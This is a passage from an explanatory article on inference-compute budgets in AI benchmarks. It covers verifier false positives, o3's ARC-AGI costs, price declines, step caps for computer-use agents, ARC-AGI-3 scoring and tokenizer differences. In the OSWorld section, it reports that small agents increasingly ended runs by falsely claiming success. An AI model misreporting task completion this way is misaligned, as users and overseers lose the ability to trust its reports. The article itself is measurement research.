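| 1,000 | 100% | 29% | 67% |

Iyengar gives the general formula. If *a* is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a right answer within *N* attempts is

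(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the ceiling is *a*/*s*. The checker in the example is nearly as good as a perfect one with ten attempts, but it loses most of the coverage with 100. Rejecting right answers also lowers the ceiling when the checker accepts wrong ones. If it passed only half of the right answers, the ceiling would drop from 29% to 17%.

The ceiling is lowest on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones that need many attempts. With the same 5% error rate, the ceiling is 99% for a task the model gets right on 80% of attempts and 2% for a task it gets right once in a thousand attempts.

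*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. Models resampled until a program passed the original tests, and that program was then graded with a much larger set of tests. For the weaker models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than single unchecked attempts by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no number of extra attempts could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy.

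They also asked how many attempts would be worth making if computation were free but wrong programs did damage. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in that comparison. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts at all. The best limit also depended on the model, because false positives built up faster for some models than for others.

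Iyengar's results are compatible with this, although they show tests accepting a larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while the other study measures the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to correct and so more likely to pass, but it writes fewer of them. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong one's. Testers still have to measure a checker's error rate again whenever they change the model.

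Asking several judges instead of one helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar tested eight judge models on attempts from Llama 3.1 70B and found that a third of the wrong MATH answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls made almost no difference on MATH. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, it added 4.8 percentage points when the model had 64 attempts.

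A strict checker can also hurt results when there are few attempts. In Iyengar's data on a software agent, requiring a judge model's approval lowered the single-attempt solve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

### Reading "n = 100"

If a developer reports a MATH score "with n = 100" but no selection rule, a reader can't tell what the score means. In the 2024 study, the same 100 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 82.9% by coverage and about 40% when selection rules were used to choose an answer.

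Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it overstates what a user would receive unless a successful attempt is easy to recognise. A majority-vote score is close to what a user would get, and the exact number of attempts matters less because 1,000 would probably give nearly the same result.

When a checker chooses the answer, the reader also needs to know how often it accepts wrong answers and whether the same tests were used for grading. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false positives only because they graded with a second, larger set of tests. The budget should also include the computation used for checking. According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, beating a plain majority vote can take 10 to 128 times as much computation per question, and *n* doesn't count any of it.

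Even the average score is less precise than one might expect from 100 attempts per problem. Attempts at one problem tend to succeed or fail together because they share its difficulty. Bay and Yearick measure this with a correlation ρ, which makes *n* attempts at one problem equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) attempts at separate problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, ρ was 0.48, so 100 attempts at one problem estimate the model's average success rate about as precisely as one attempt at each of two problems.

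## Dollars per task in OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI

Measuring a test in dollars puts long and short attempts, and cheap and expensive models, on one scale, while a count of attempts doesn't show how much each one costs. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, made cost a required part of its results in December 2024, after testing a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but language models had done badly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

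At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with six samples per task and again with 1,024. The tests used 400 public tasks and 100 "semi-private" tasks, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score, semi-private tasks | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Score, public tasks | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Tokens per semi-private task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per semi-private task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
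| Cost per semi-private task, at a December 2025 price | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize reports that the larger setting used 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample on the semi-private tasks, so almost all the extra computation went into making more samples. Time per task rose only elevenfold, presumably because many samples ran at once. ARC Prize did not know how the system got from 1,024 samples to an answer, but suspected that it used an evaluator model.

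The larger setting solved about 12 more of the 100 semi-private tasks and cost about $453,000 more, or $38,000 for each additional task solved. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it used six samples per task, and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024. OpenAI had also trained this model on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

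### One run, three prices

The dollar figures were estimates from the start, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public tasks. The run used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger setting at first.

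In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Its co-founder Mike Knoop thought o1-pro was a closer match for o3 because of how much computation it used. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the estimate for the larger setting rose from around $3,000 per task to possibly $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed the price again, to OpenAI's o3-pro rate of $80 per million tokens.

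Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives:

| Date of price | Per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The tokens and scores are the same in every row. But ARC Prize's public leaderboard had a $10,000 spending limit, and o3's 75.7% took first place because the six-sample run cost less than that. At the March price, that run would have cost about $20,000 on the semi-private tasks alone, and o3 would not have qualified.

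ARC Prize's own table still seems to mix two of these prices. It lists the six-sample run on the public tasks at $66,772, calculated at the March price, while the other rows use $80 per million tokens. This makes a public task appear to cost $167 and a semi-private one $26, but at $80 per million tokens the public task comes to about $22.

According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one behind the December result, with less computation available at test time and no direct training on the benchmark. Nobody could therefore buy the December result at any of these prices. The released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left that result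 off the leaderboard because so many answers were missing. The 82% probably overstates what the model could do, because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones.

### Plotting score against cost

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers the newest, interactive version of the benchmark, plots each system's score against its cost per task. A ranking by score alone would put o3's 1,024-sample run above its six-sample run without showing the difference in cost. On the leaderboard, lines connect one model's results at different reasoning settings to show how its score changes with more reasoning, and ARC Prize notes that these lines typically level off. The chart leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, which would exclude o3's 87.5% result.

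The April 2025 results show how cost can separate models with similar scores. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of 120 puzzles, o3 at its low setting scored 1.9% for $1.22 per task. The smaller o4-mini, at its medium setting, scored 2.3% for $0.23 per task. The scores differ by less than one puzzle, effectively a tie, but o4-mini cost less than a fifth as much.

*Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analog circuits, has a similar plot with much higher scores. A score of about 88% costs less than $3 for all 150 answers, and about 95% costs around $8. The last 3.5 points up to the top score cost another $20. The most expensive models, recent versions of Claude Fable and Opus, cost more than twice as much as the top scorer, Gemini 4 Carbon, but don't score higher.

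### Ord on logarithmic charts

ARC Prize's o3 chart had a logarithmic cost axis. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, argues that many people misread such charts, because a straight line looks like steady progress while the cost is rising exponentially. If the score *S* rises by *b* points for every tenfold increase in cost *C*, then

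*S* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, and so *C* = 10^((*S* − *a*)/*b*).

Between its two settings, o3 gained 11.8 points for about 170 times the tokens, which makes *b* about 5.3. If the line continued, another 11.8 points would take the score to 99.3% and the cost to about $775,000 per task. This only illustrates how steeply cost rises with score, because two data points can't establish a straight line and any such curve has to bend before it reaches 100%.

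Ord calls exponentially rising cost the signature of brute force. Brown and colleagues' repeated-sampling curves also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, so a straight line alone can't show that a reasoning model is doing anything cleverer than repeated sampling. The comparison fits o3 well because its two settings appear to have differed mainly in the number of samples.

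The chart also made it hard to tell how much o3 had improved on its predecessor, o1, because ARC Prize never tested the two at the same cost. Ord estimates that o3 used more than ten times as much computation as o1 at their low settings, and more than a thousand times as much at their high ones. He thinks o3 probably performed better for the money, but considers the evidence weak. Better evidence would be curves that cover some of the same costs, with the new model's curve rising more steeply or levelling off at a higher score.

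The larger setting cost about $3,000 per task at the time, for a task that Ord says an untrained person would do for $3. Ord expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to cut the cost of computation about fourfold a year, which would close that thousandfold gap in about five years.

### How fast prices fall

Ord's formula describes how much a higher score costs on a given date, but the same score can cost much less later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, argues this with an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost. The token count fell almost ninefold and the cost only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much. Token prices alone would have made GPT-5.2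 look like the more expensive way to reach that score.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated the general decline in cost at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had found the same range in *The Price of Progress* (2025), using records of what it cost to run leading models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks.

Epoch's newer estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach each score over time on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For a newly reached score, it fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors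 catch up.

In the paper's main example, o3 could score 75% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. The example dates o3 to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until April. The January release was o3-mini, so either the date or the model name is wrong.

Better chips account for a small part of the decline. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year. For the price to fall 13-fold a year, other factors such as smaller models, more efficient software, shorter answers and lower profit margins would have to cut it almost ninefold a year. At 13-fold a year, Ord's thousandfold gap would close in under three years, but that is optimistic given the slowdown Roodman and Bye found.

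All these estimates rely on benchmarks, so they may exaggerate the decline. Epoch AI notes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and be more brittle elsewhere.

### What a dollar measures

Testers can also set the budget itself in dollars. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) tested five models with spending caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. It used dollars rather than tokens because models differ in price and in how they divide text into tokens. Scores rose with the cap, and they rose most for models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, because the lowest caps bought very few of those tokens. If Anthropic had halved Fable's price, the same model would probably have scored higher at $1. At the higher caps, models on average did not spend the full amount.

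Under any one cap, a model scored lower on the tasks where it spent more. Models use more tokens on harder tasks and are also more likely to fail them, so this pattern doesn't show that spending more lowered the scores.

The price a customer pays may be above or below what the provider spends on chips and electricity. It can also depend on who runs the model. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, through a service that chooses among several providers, whose charges ranged from $0.17 to $0.60 per million output tokens. Prices can also rise. Another model in the study, deepseek-v4-flash, later cost about twice its initial price.

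Caching also affects cost, and testers can't always see it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculated costs from list prices on 6 October 2026 and applied the discount for cached tokens where records were available. There were none for Gemini and GLM models, so their costs are upper bounds. A run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $0.055 with GLM, and the true gap may be wider. For one group of models, the treatment of caching determined whether adding a layer of definitions explaining a database saved money. The layer raised costs to about 1.1 times the original in the main calculation, but lowered them to 0.93 times when all repeated text was billed at the cached price.

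### Cheaper scores and costlier tasks

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 64 benchmarks into a single measure of quality and estimated how the list price per token changed for models of equal quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Models already on sale hardly got cheaper, so almost all the decline came from new models that were better for the same price.

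A 40% fall in a year is a 1.7-fold drop, far less than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold. They track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu averages over all the models on sale. Zhu's main figure is also a price per token, so it misses any saving from shorter answers. List prices leave out bulk discounts and private agreements, so Zhu thinks actual prices fell faster. The data can't be used to test Epoch's estimate directly.

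The first version of Zhu's paper also reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was rising faster than token prices were falling. The evidence was weak. Zhu calculated the gap between the trends in price per task and price per token in three ways. Two gave intervals that included zero, and the third only just excluded it. When Zhu estimated the trends over 13-month windows instead of seven-month ones, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. Zhu withdrew the finding in a November 2026 revision.

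Even so, a flat or rising price per task would be compatible with Epoch's result, as these invented figures show:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's best | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 |
| This year's best | $5 | 30,000 | $0.15 |
| This year's cheapest equal to last year's best | $2 | 5,000 | $0.01 |

Last year's performance now costs a tenth as much. A customer who always buys the best model pays half as much per token but 50% more per task.

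*Razavi-Bench* found both trends in real data. The cost of reaching a given score fell sharply. But among correct answers to the same question, recent ones cost more, because answer length had grown faster than token prices had fallen. Across questions that both older and recent models had answered correctly, the median cost still fell slightly, from 5.2 to 3.9 cents, because cheaper models could now answer them.

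### Restating a $100 budget a year later

ARC Prize's $10,000 limit comes to $100 for each of the 100 semi-private tasks. That would have paid for about 30 samples from the o3 preview at the December 2024 price, three at the March 2025 price, and 22 at the December 2025 price.

A tester who wants to restate the $100 for December 2025 first has to decide what should stay the same. Using the average annual rates above:

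| What stays the same | Equivalent of $100 a year later |
|---|---|
| The number of samples from the o3 preview | $133 |
| The number of tokens, from a model of equal quality (Zhu) | $60 |
| The score, from the cheapest model that reaches it (Roodman and Bye) | $8 |

If the tester leaves the limit at $100, that will buy about 13 times as much computation as the old score requires. Scores may then rise partly because computation got cheaper, and the tester can't tell from the dollar limit alone how much of the rise is due to the lower price.

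## Step limits in tests of computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates ordinary software by looking at screenshots and replying with clicks and keystrokes. Testers usually limit the number of steps it may take. Unlike a dollar limit, a step limit doesn't let the agent do more when providers cut their prices.

*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) defines a step as one observation, such as a screenshot, and the mouse or keyboard actions that follow it. It does not fix the number of actions in a step, so one scaffold could click on a field, type a name and press Enter in a single step, while another might take three.

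Testers need a limit because a stuck agent often keeps going. Aggarwal and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Flash spent 78% of its steps in failed runs retrying actions that had had no effect, compared with 39% in successful runs. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior in agents that forecast developments in research, such as which papers will be cited most. About 500 of the 1,759 runs they examined hit a limit on exchanges, and a judge model attributed 56% of these to looping.

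### Raising the cap on CUA-World-Long

Aggarwal and colleagues built CUA-World-Long, a benchmark of 200 long tasks, each in a different program, from medical imaging tools to business software. A model checks each run against a list of subtasks, using reference answers that the agent can't see, and the run passes only if the agent completed every subtask.

These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with the number of tasks worked out from the pass rates:

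| Step cap | Average steps used | Tasks passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 50 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 100 | about 100 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 200 | about 200 | 13 | 6.5% |
| 500 | about 400 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | about 1,300 | 23 | 11.5% |

Raising the cap from 50 to 100 steps let the agent pass one more task, and raising it to 200 let it pass eight more. The researchers infer that most of the tasks probably take more than 100 steps, in which case no agent could complete them at the two lowest caps. A person would also fail many of the tasks at those caps, because people often need more than 200 steps. But the agent passed four tasks within 50 steps, so some can be completed even under a low cap.

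The checker also makes the lowest pass rates uncertain. It agreed with human graders 93% of the time on 60 runs from a set of shorter tasks, and an error rate of 7% would be large next to a pass rate of 2%.

Raising the cap from 500 to 2,000 steps roughly tripled the number Gemini used. The researchers also removed a spending limit of $5 per task, so the table doesn't separate out how much of the last gain came from the extra steps. In the longest runs, Gemini's steps cost just over a cent each on average. At that price $5 pays for about 400 steps, so the spending limit may have ended some runs before the 500th step.

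For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the spending limit mattered more than the step limit. It was allowed 500 steps, but it used up its $5 within about 100 and passed 3.0% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 7.5%. With no spending limit and a cap of 2,000 steps, it passed 27.5%, compared with Gemini's 11.5%. It averaged only 242 steps and about $18 per task. A reader who knew only the step caps could wrongly attribute the improvement to the extra steps, when most of it came from the extra spending.

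A higher cap can't help an agent that stops early because it wrongly judges the task complete. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore added an auditor, a second model that checks all the screenshots whenever the agent declares the task complete. If something is missing, the auditor describes it and the agent continues. This raised Gemini's pass rate from 11.5% to 14.0% under the same 2,000-step cap. The gain is only five tasks, which could be due to chance. The auditor may also have to process more than a thousand screenshots, and the step count doesn't include that work.

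### Small models on OSWorld

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) found much smaller gains from allowing more steps. They tested four open models, small enough to run on a single data-center chip, on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks on real operating systems. They used OSWorld's standard caps of 15, 50 and 100 steps.

For most of the models, success rates hardly changed as the step limit rose from 15 to 100. The Qwen3 models improved somewhat between 15 and 50 but gained little after that. The steps and tokens used per task both rose steadily.

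As the step cap rose, the types of failure changed more than the success rate. Lee and Choi sorted the failures of the larger Qwen3 model and found that fewer runs ended at the limit and more ended with the agent claiming a success it hadn't achieved. The extra steps mostly let the agent continue with its mistakes, although many of the failures at 15 steps had looked like cases of running out of time.

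This is better evidence of a ceiling than a flat curve alone, because the researchers also checked what ended the failed runs. It applies to small models on OSWorld, though, and GPT-5.4's results on CUA-World-Long show that a stronger model can gain a lot from a larger budget. Lee and Choi suggest giving small agents a way to verify that a task is complete, as the auditor does in the other study.

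### How much computation a step contains

On CUA-World-Long, each step cost just over one cent for Gemini and about seven cents for GPT-5.4. Part of the gap may come from the scaffolds, because GPT-5.4 ran in OpenAI's own scaffold, while Gemini ran in one the researchers adapted from another model's.

Even with the same model, the number of tokens an agent uses per step depends on how much history it sees. Lee and Choi gave their agents zero, one, four or eight earlier screenshots along with the current one. The average success rate was about 18% with no earlier screenshots, over 25% with one, 28.6% with four and 27.2% with eight. Agents with longer histories took fewer steps per task but used more tokens, because a prompt with eight earlier screenshots contains nine images instead of one.

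A scaffold can also put several model calls into one step. In another part of the study, one model drafted up to four plans for each step and picked the best, and a second model turned that plan into screen coordinates. Under the same 15-step cap, this scaffold used far more tokens than a single agent and solved fewer tasks.

Ye and colleagues measured how token use grew when they raised their limit from 15 exchanges to 50, a 3.3-fold increase. Their agents used a command line instead of a screen. Here are four of the 11 models:

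| Model | Accuracy, limit of 15 | Accuracy, limit of 50 | Growth in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 41.2% | 5.8-fold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.2% | 55.8% | 3.4-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 53.6% | 1.5-fold |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 40.1% | 1.4-fold |

The paper says token use often grew faster than proportionally, but its figures show this clearly only for the three Claude models. Growth was about proportional for the two Gemini 3 models and slower for the other six. Agents that keep working up to a higher limit reread a growing history, while those that finish early use no more tokens than they did under the lower limit. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the same limits and similar gains in accuracy, so a reader could not tell from the limits or the scores how differently their token use had grown.

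### Counting people's actions

Unlike tokens, steps can be counted for people as well as agents. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of ARC Prize's puzzles, bases its whole score on comparing the two counts. Each puzzle is a turn-based game on a grid of coloured cells, with several levels and no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines an action as a move that affects the game, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and doesn't count reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model.

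The paper argues for this unit because actions measure how much experience a player needs to learn something new. Taking fewer actions also reduces risk in settings where a wrong move does damage. A player that tries every option at random scores badly, even if it eventually succeeds.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had about ten members of the public play each game for the first time. The baseline for a level, *h*, is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions scores

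(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The paper's text gives a maximum score of 115%, but its formula would allow 132%. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Later levels count for more in a game's total, which can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of steps on a level, because a full evaluation can cost tens of thousands of dollars. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, since an agent that finished after that point would earn less than 4% for the level. But agents play the levels in order, so an agent stopped on one level also can't score on the later ones, which are worth more.

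In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports much better results by September. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its best score was 99.9%, in a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best score was 62.7%. On games that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was preserved.

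This scoring doesn't penalize reasoning, so a model can reason more to take fewer actions. In the standard scaffold, Astra scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting, at a cost of about $48,000, and 62.7% at its maximum setting, at a cost of about $26,000. The maximum setting presumably cost less because the model wasted fewer moves.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent isn't penalized for programs it runs on its own side either. In one scaffold with a code interpreter, Astra wrote models of the games and search programs to plan its moves, including a maze solver. Moves tried in a simulation like this don't count as actions. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people in the study had no code interpreter or notepad. They also had a time limit of 30 minutes per game, according to *VISTA* (2026),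 a paper on a visual scaffold for such games.

### Objections to the human comparison

ARC-AGI-3 was originally scored against a higher standard than it is now. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten human players, and a level score couldn't exceed 100%. The Decoder's launch report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, warned that the benchmark didn't measure people and machines on the same scale. ARC Prize switched to the median player in April. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, its account of the change, says that a lucky early choice could determine the lowest possible number of actions in at least one level, so a tight baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum level score to 115% so that one weak level would do less harm to a strong player's total. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage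 point.

The baseline still leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. In the data it released for the 25 public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%), so most plays would have scored below 100% on the same scale. The blogger momom2 argues in *momom2's shortform* that this choice of metric guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below human level and hides anything above it, making the result nearly binary.

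The formula gives partial credit, such as the 25% for taking twice as many actions. But ARC Prize reports a nearly binary pattern in the strongest models, which generally complete a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it.

The complaint about hidden differences above human level has become more important as scores have risen. *Tycho* (2026), a paper on an agent for these games, notes that the capped score compresses such differences. It describes two versions of the agent that both completed 162 levels, one with 9,442 actions and the other with 11,576. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, so the score barely separates the two models.

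*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts action counts as useful evidence but argues that human-like efficiency shouldn't define good reasoning. In the CUA-World runs, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash went back to check its work in 91% of successful runs and 70% of failed ones. In office software, such a check can mean reopening a file or returning to an earlier screen, so a score that rewarded fewer steps would penalise it.

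## Claude Opus 4.7, hidden reasoning and why token counts are not comparable

A token limit covers the reasoning and rereading inside each step, which a step limit leaves out. But the amount of text in a token differs between models, and sometimes between versions of the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it kept the price per token of Opus 4.6 but changed how the model divides text into tokens, so the same text usually came to more tokens.

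### How a tokenizer splits text

A tokenizer is software that converts text into tokens and back. Developers usually build one with a method such as byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters. It finds the most common adjacent pair in a large sample of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. In English, it might join "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". The finished tokenizer applies the same merges to new text, so a common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several.

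Developers build their tokenizers with different samples and rules, so the same text can produce different token counts. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, give the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is five tokens for Google's Gemini models and nine for early Llama models. The gap can be wider for numbers. According to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), two Claude models appear to group digits in threes, while Qwen2.5 uses a token for each digit. A 40-digit number would therefore take 14 tokens in the Claude models and 40 in Qwen2.5.

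Even a single model can produce the same text with different token counts, because it writes one token at a time and sometimes builds a word from shorter tokens than usual. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) gives an example in which one model wrote the same output twice and the second version cost 7.7% more.

### How much the count rose

Anthropic said that the new tokenizer turns the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Most outside counts were near the top of that range or above it. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that the developer Abhishek Ray measured ratios of 1.47 for technical documentation, 1.445 for a file of instructions to the agent, and 1.325 for typical content from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The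 ratio was lower for ordinary prose, and token counts for Chinese and Japanese text barely changed.

A limit of 50 million tokens on Opus 4.7 may therefore cover only as much text as 37 million tokens did on Opus 4.6, based on the top of Anthropic's range, or 34 million based on Ray's figure for technical documentation.

In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville analyzed over a million requests from people who switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. These people sent different prompts to each version, so Summerville compared Anthropic's token counts with a simple count based on characters. Relative to that count, Opus 4.7's token counts were 42% to 45% higher than Opus 4.6's for prompts under 10,000 tokens and 32% to 34% higher for longer ones.

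For prompts above 2,000 tokens, costs rose by 12% to 27%, which was less than the rise in token counts. Much of the additional input was repeated text, which Anthropic bills at a 90% discount. For prompts under 2,000 tokens, costs fell slightly because Opus 4.7 gave much shorter answers.

A model that needs more tokens for the same text may also write less text. In *OckBench*, a benchmark of 200 mathematics, coding and science problems (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), Opus 4.6 wrote an average of 28,600 tokens per problem and Opus 4.7 wrote 7,500. Their accuracy was similar, at 84.5% and 83.0%. The leaderboard gives no reasoning setting for either model, so different settings may explain part of the drop. But the nearly fourfold drop is far larger than the effect of Opus 4.7's tokenizer, which increased the token count.

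### Why estimates range from 10% to twofold

Du and colleagues also checked whether tokenizers could explain the differences between models in their results. They counted the tokens in everything one model had written on the benchmark, including its reasoning, using the tokenizers of several mainstream models. The totals differed by at most 10%.

*Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that picks a model for each tool-use request, implies a much larger gap. The paper's prices and average costs suggest that Qwen-3.5-9B read about twice as many input tokens as GPT-5.3-chat on the same requests.

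These results are compatible, partly because the researchers counted different kinds of text:

| Text | Highest count relative to lowest |
|---|---|
| One model's reasoning and answers (Du and colleagues) | up to 1.1 |
| Program code (*Token-as-a-Utility*) | 1.09 to 1.21 |
| English (*Token-as-a-Utility*) | 1.22 |
| Essays, code, web pages and similar text (Roberts and colleagues) | about 1.2 to 1.5 |
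| Input for tool-use requests, Qwen and GPT (estimated from Agarwal and colleagues' costs) | about 2 |
| Digits or emoji (Roberts and colleagues) | about 2 |
| Tamil and Khmer (*Token-as-a-Utility*) | 5.2 to 5.5 |

The figures in *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a paper on metering AI services, show why Du and colleagues, whose text was mostly mathematics, code and science, could expect a small difference. The prompts in *Switchcraft* contained tool descriptions with many names and punctuation marks. Providers may also convert those descriptions into their own formats before counting tokens, and some tasks could take several calls to the model, so part of the twofold gap could come from added text or from the model rereading text.

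Du and colleagues don't name the tokenizers they compared, so their 10% figure may not apply to Opus 4.7's. Their main conclusion still holds, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 at about the same accuracy, and even a twofold difference between tokenizers would leave a 13-fold gap. But if two models' token counts on English text differ by only 30%, the tokenizers alone could be the cause.

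### Reasoning that outsiders can't count

Providers charge for reasoning tokens as output but often show users only a summary, or nothing. A tester can recount the tokens in a visible answer with another tokenizer, but has to rely on the developer's count for hidden reasoning.

Developers don't always report thinking tokens separately. *RealityBench* (2026), which tests how well models document physical work, needed the number of thinking tokens per answer, but Anthropic reported one figure for all output. The researchers counted the tokens in the visible reply with Anthropic's tokenizer and subtracted them from the total. Both numbers come from Anthropic, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* notes that Anthropic describes the counts from its token-counting service as estimates. *The African Language Tax* (2026) left Claude and Gemini out of its main comparison of tokenizers because their developers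 provide token counts but not the tokenizers themselves.

Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, checked the bills more thoroughly than most testers. Moon calculated the cost of 360 calls from the token counts that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, then compared the totals with the change in each account's balance. This confirms that the charges follow from the reported counts, but not that the models wrote that many tokens, because the providers supply both the counts and the balances.

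Input counts can also include text the tester never sent. *Forty Questions* (2026) asked models "What is today's date?" and found that some providers billed only 11 or 12 input tokens, while others billed for long hidden instructions. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, turning on reasoning sometimes added as many input tokens as the test sentence contained.

The names of the counts can also be misleading. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models reading legal documents, explains that the output count for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra already includes reasoning tokens, and the input count includes cached tokens. A tester who added either to those counts would count them twice.

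### Effort settings and thinking budgets

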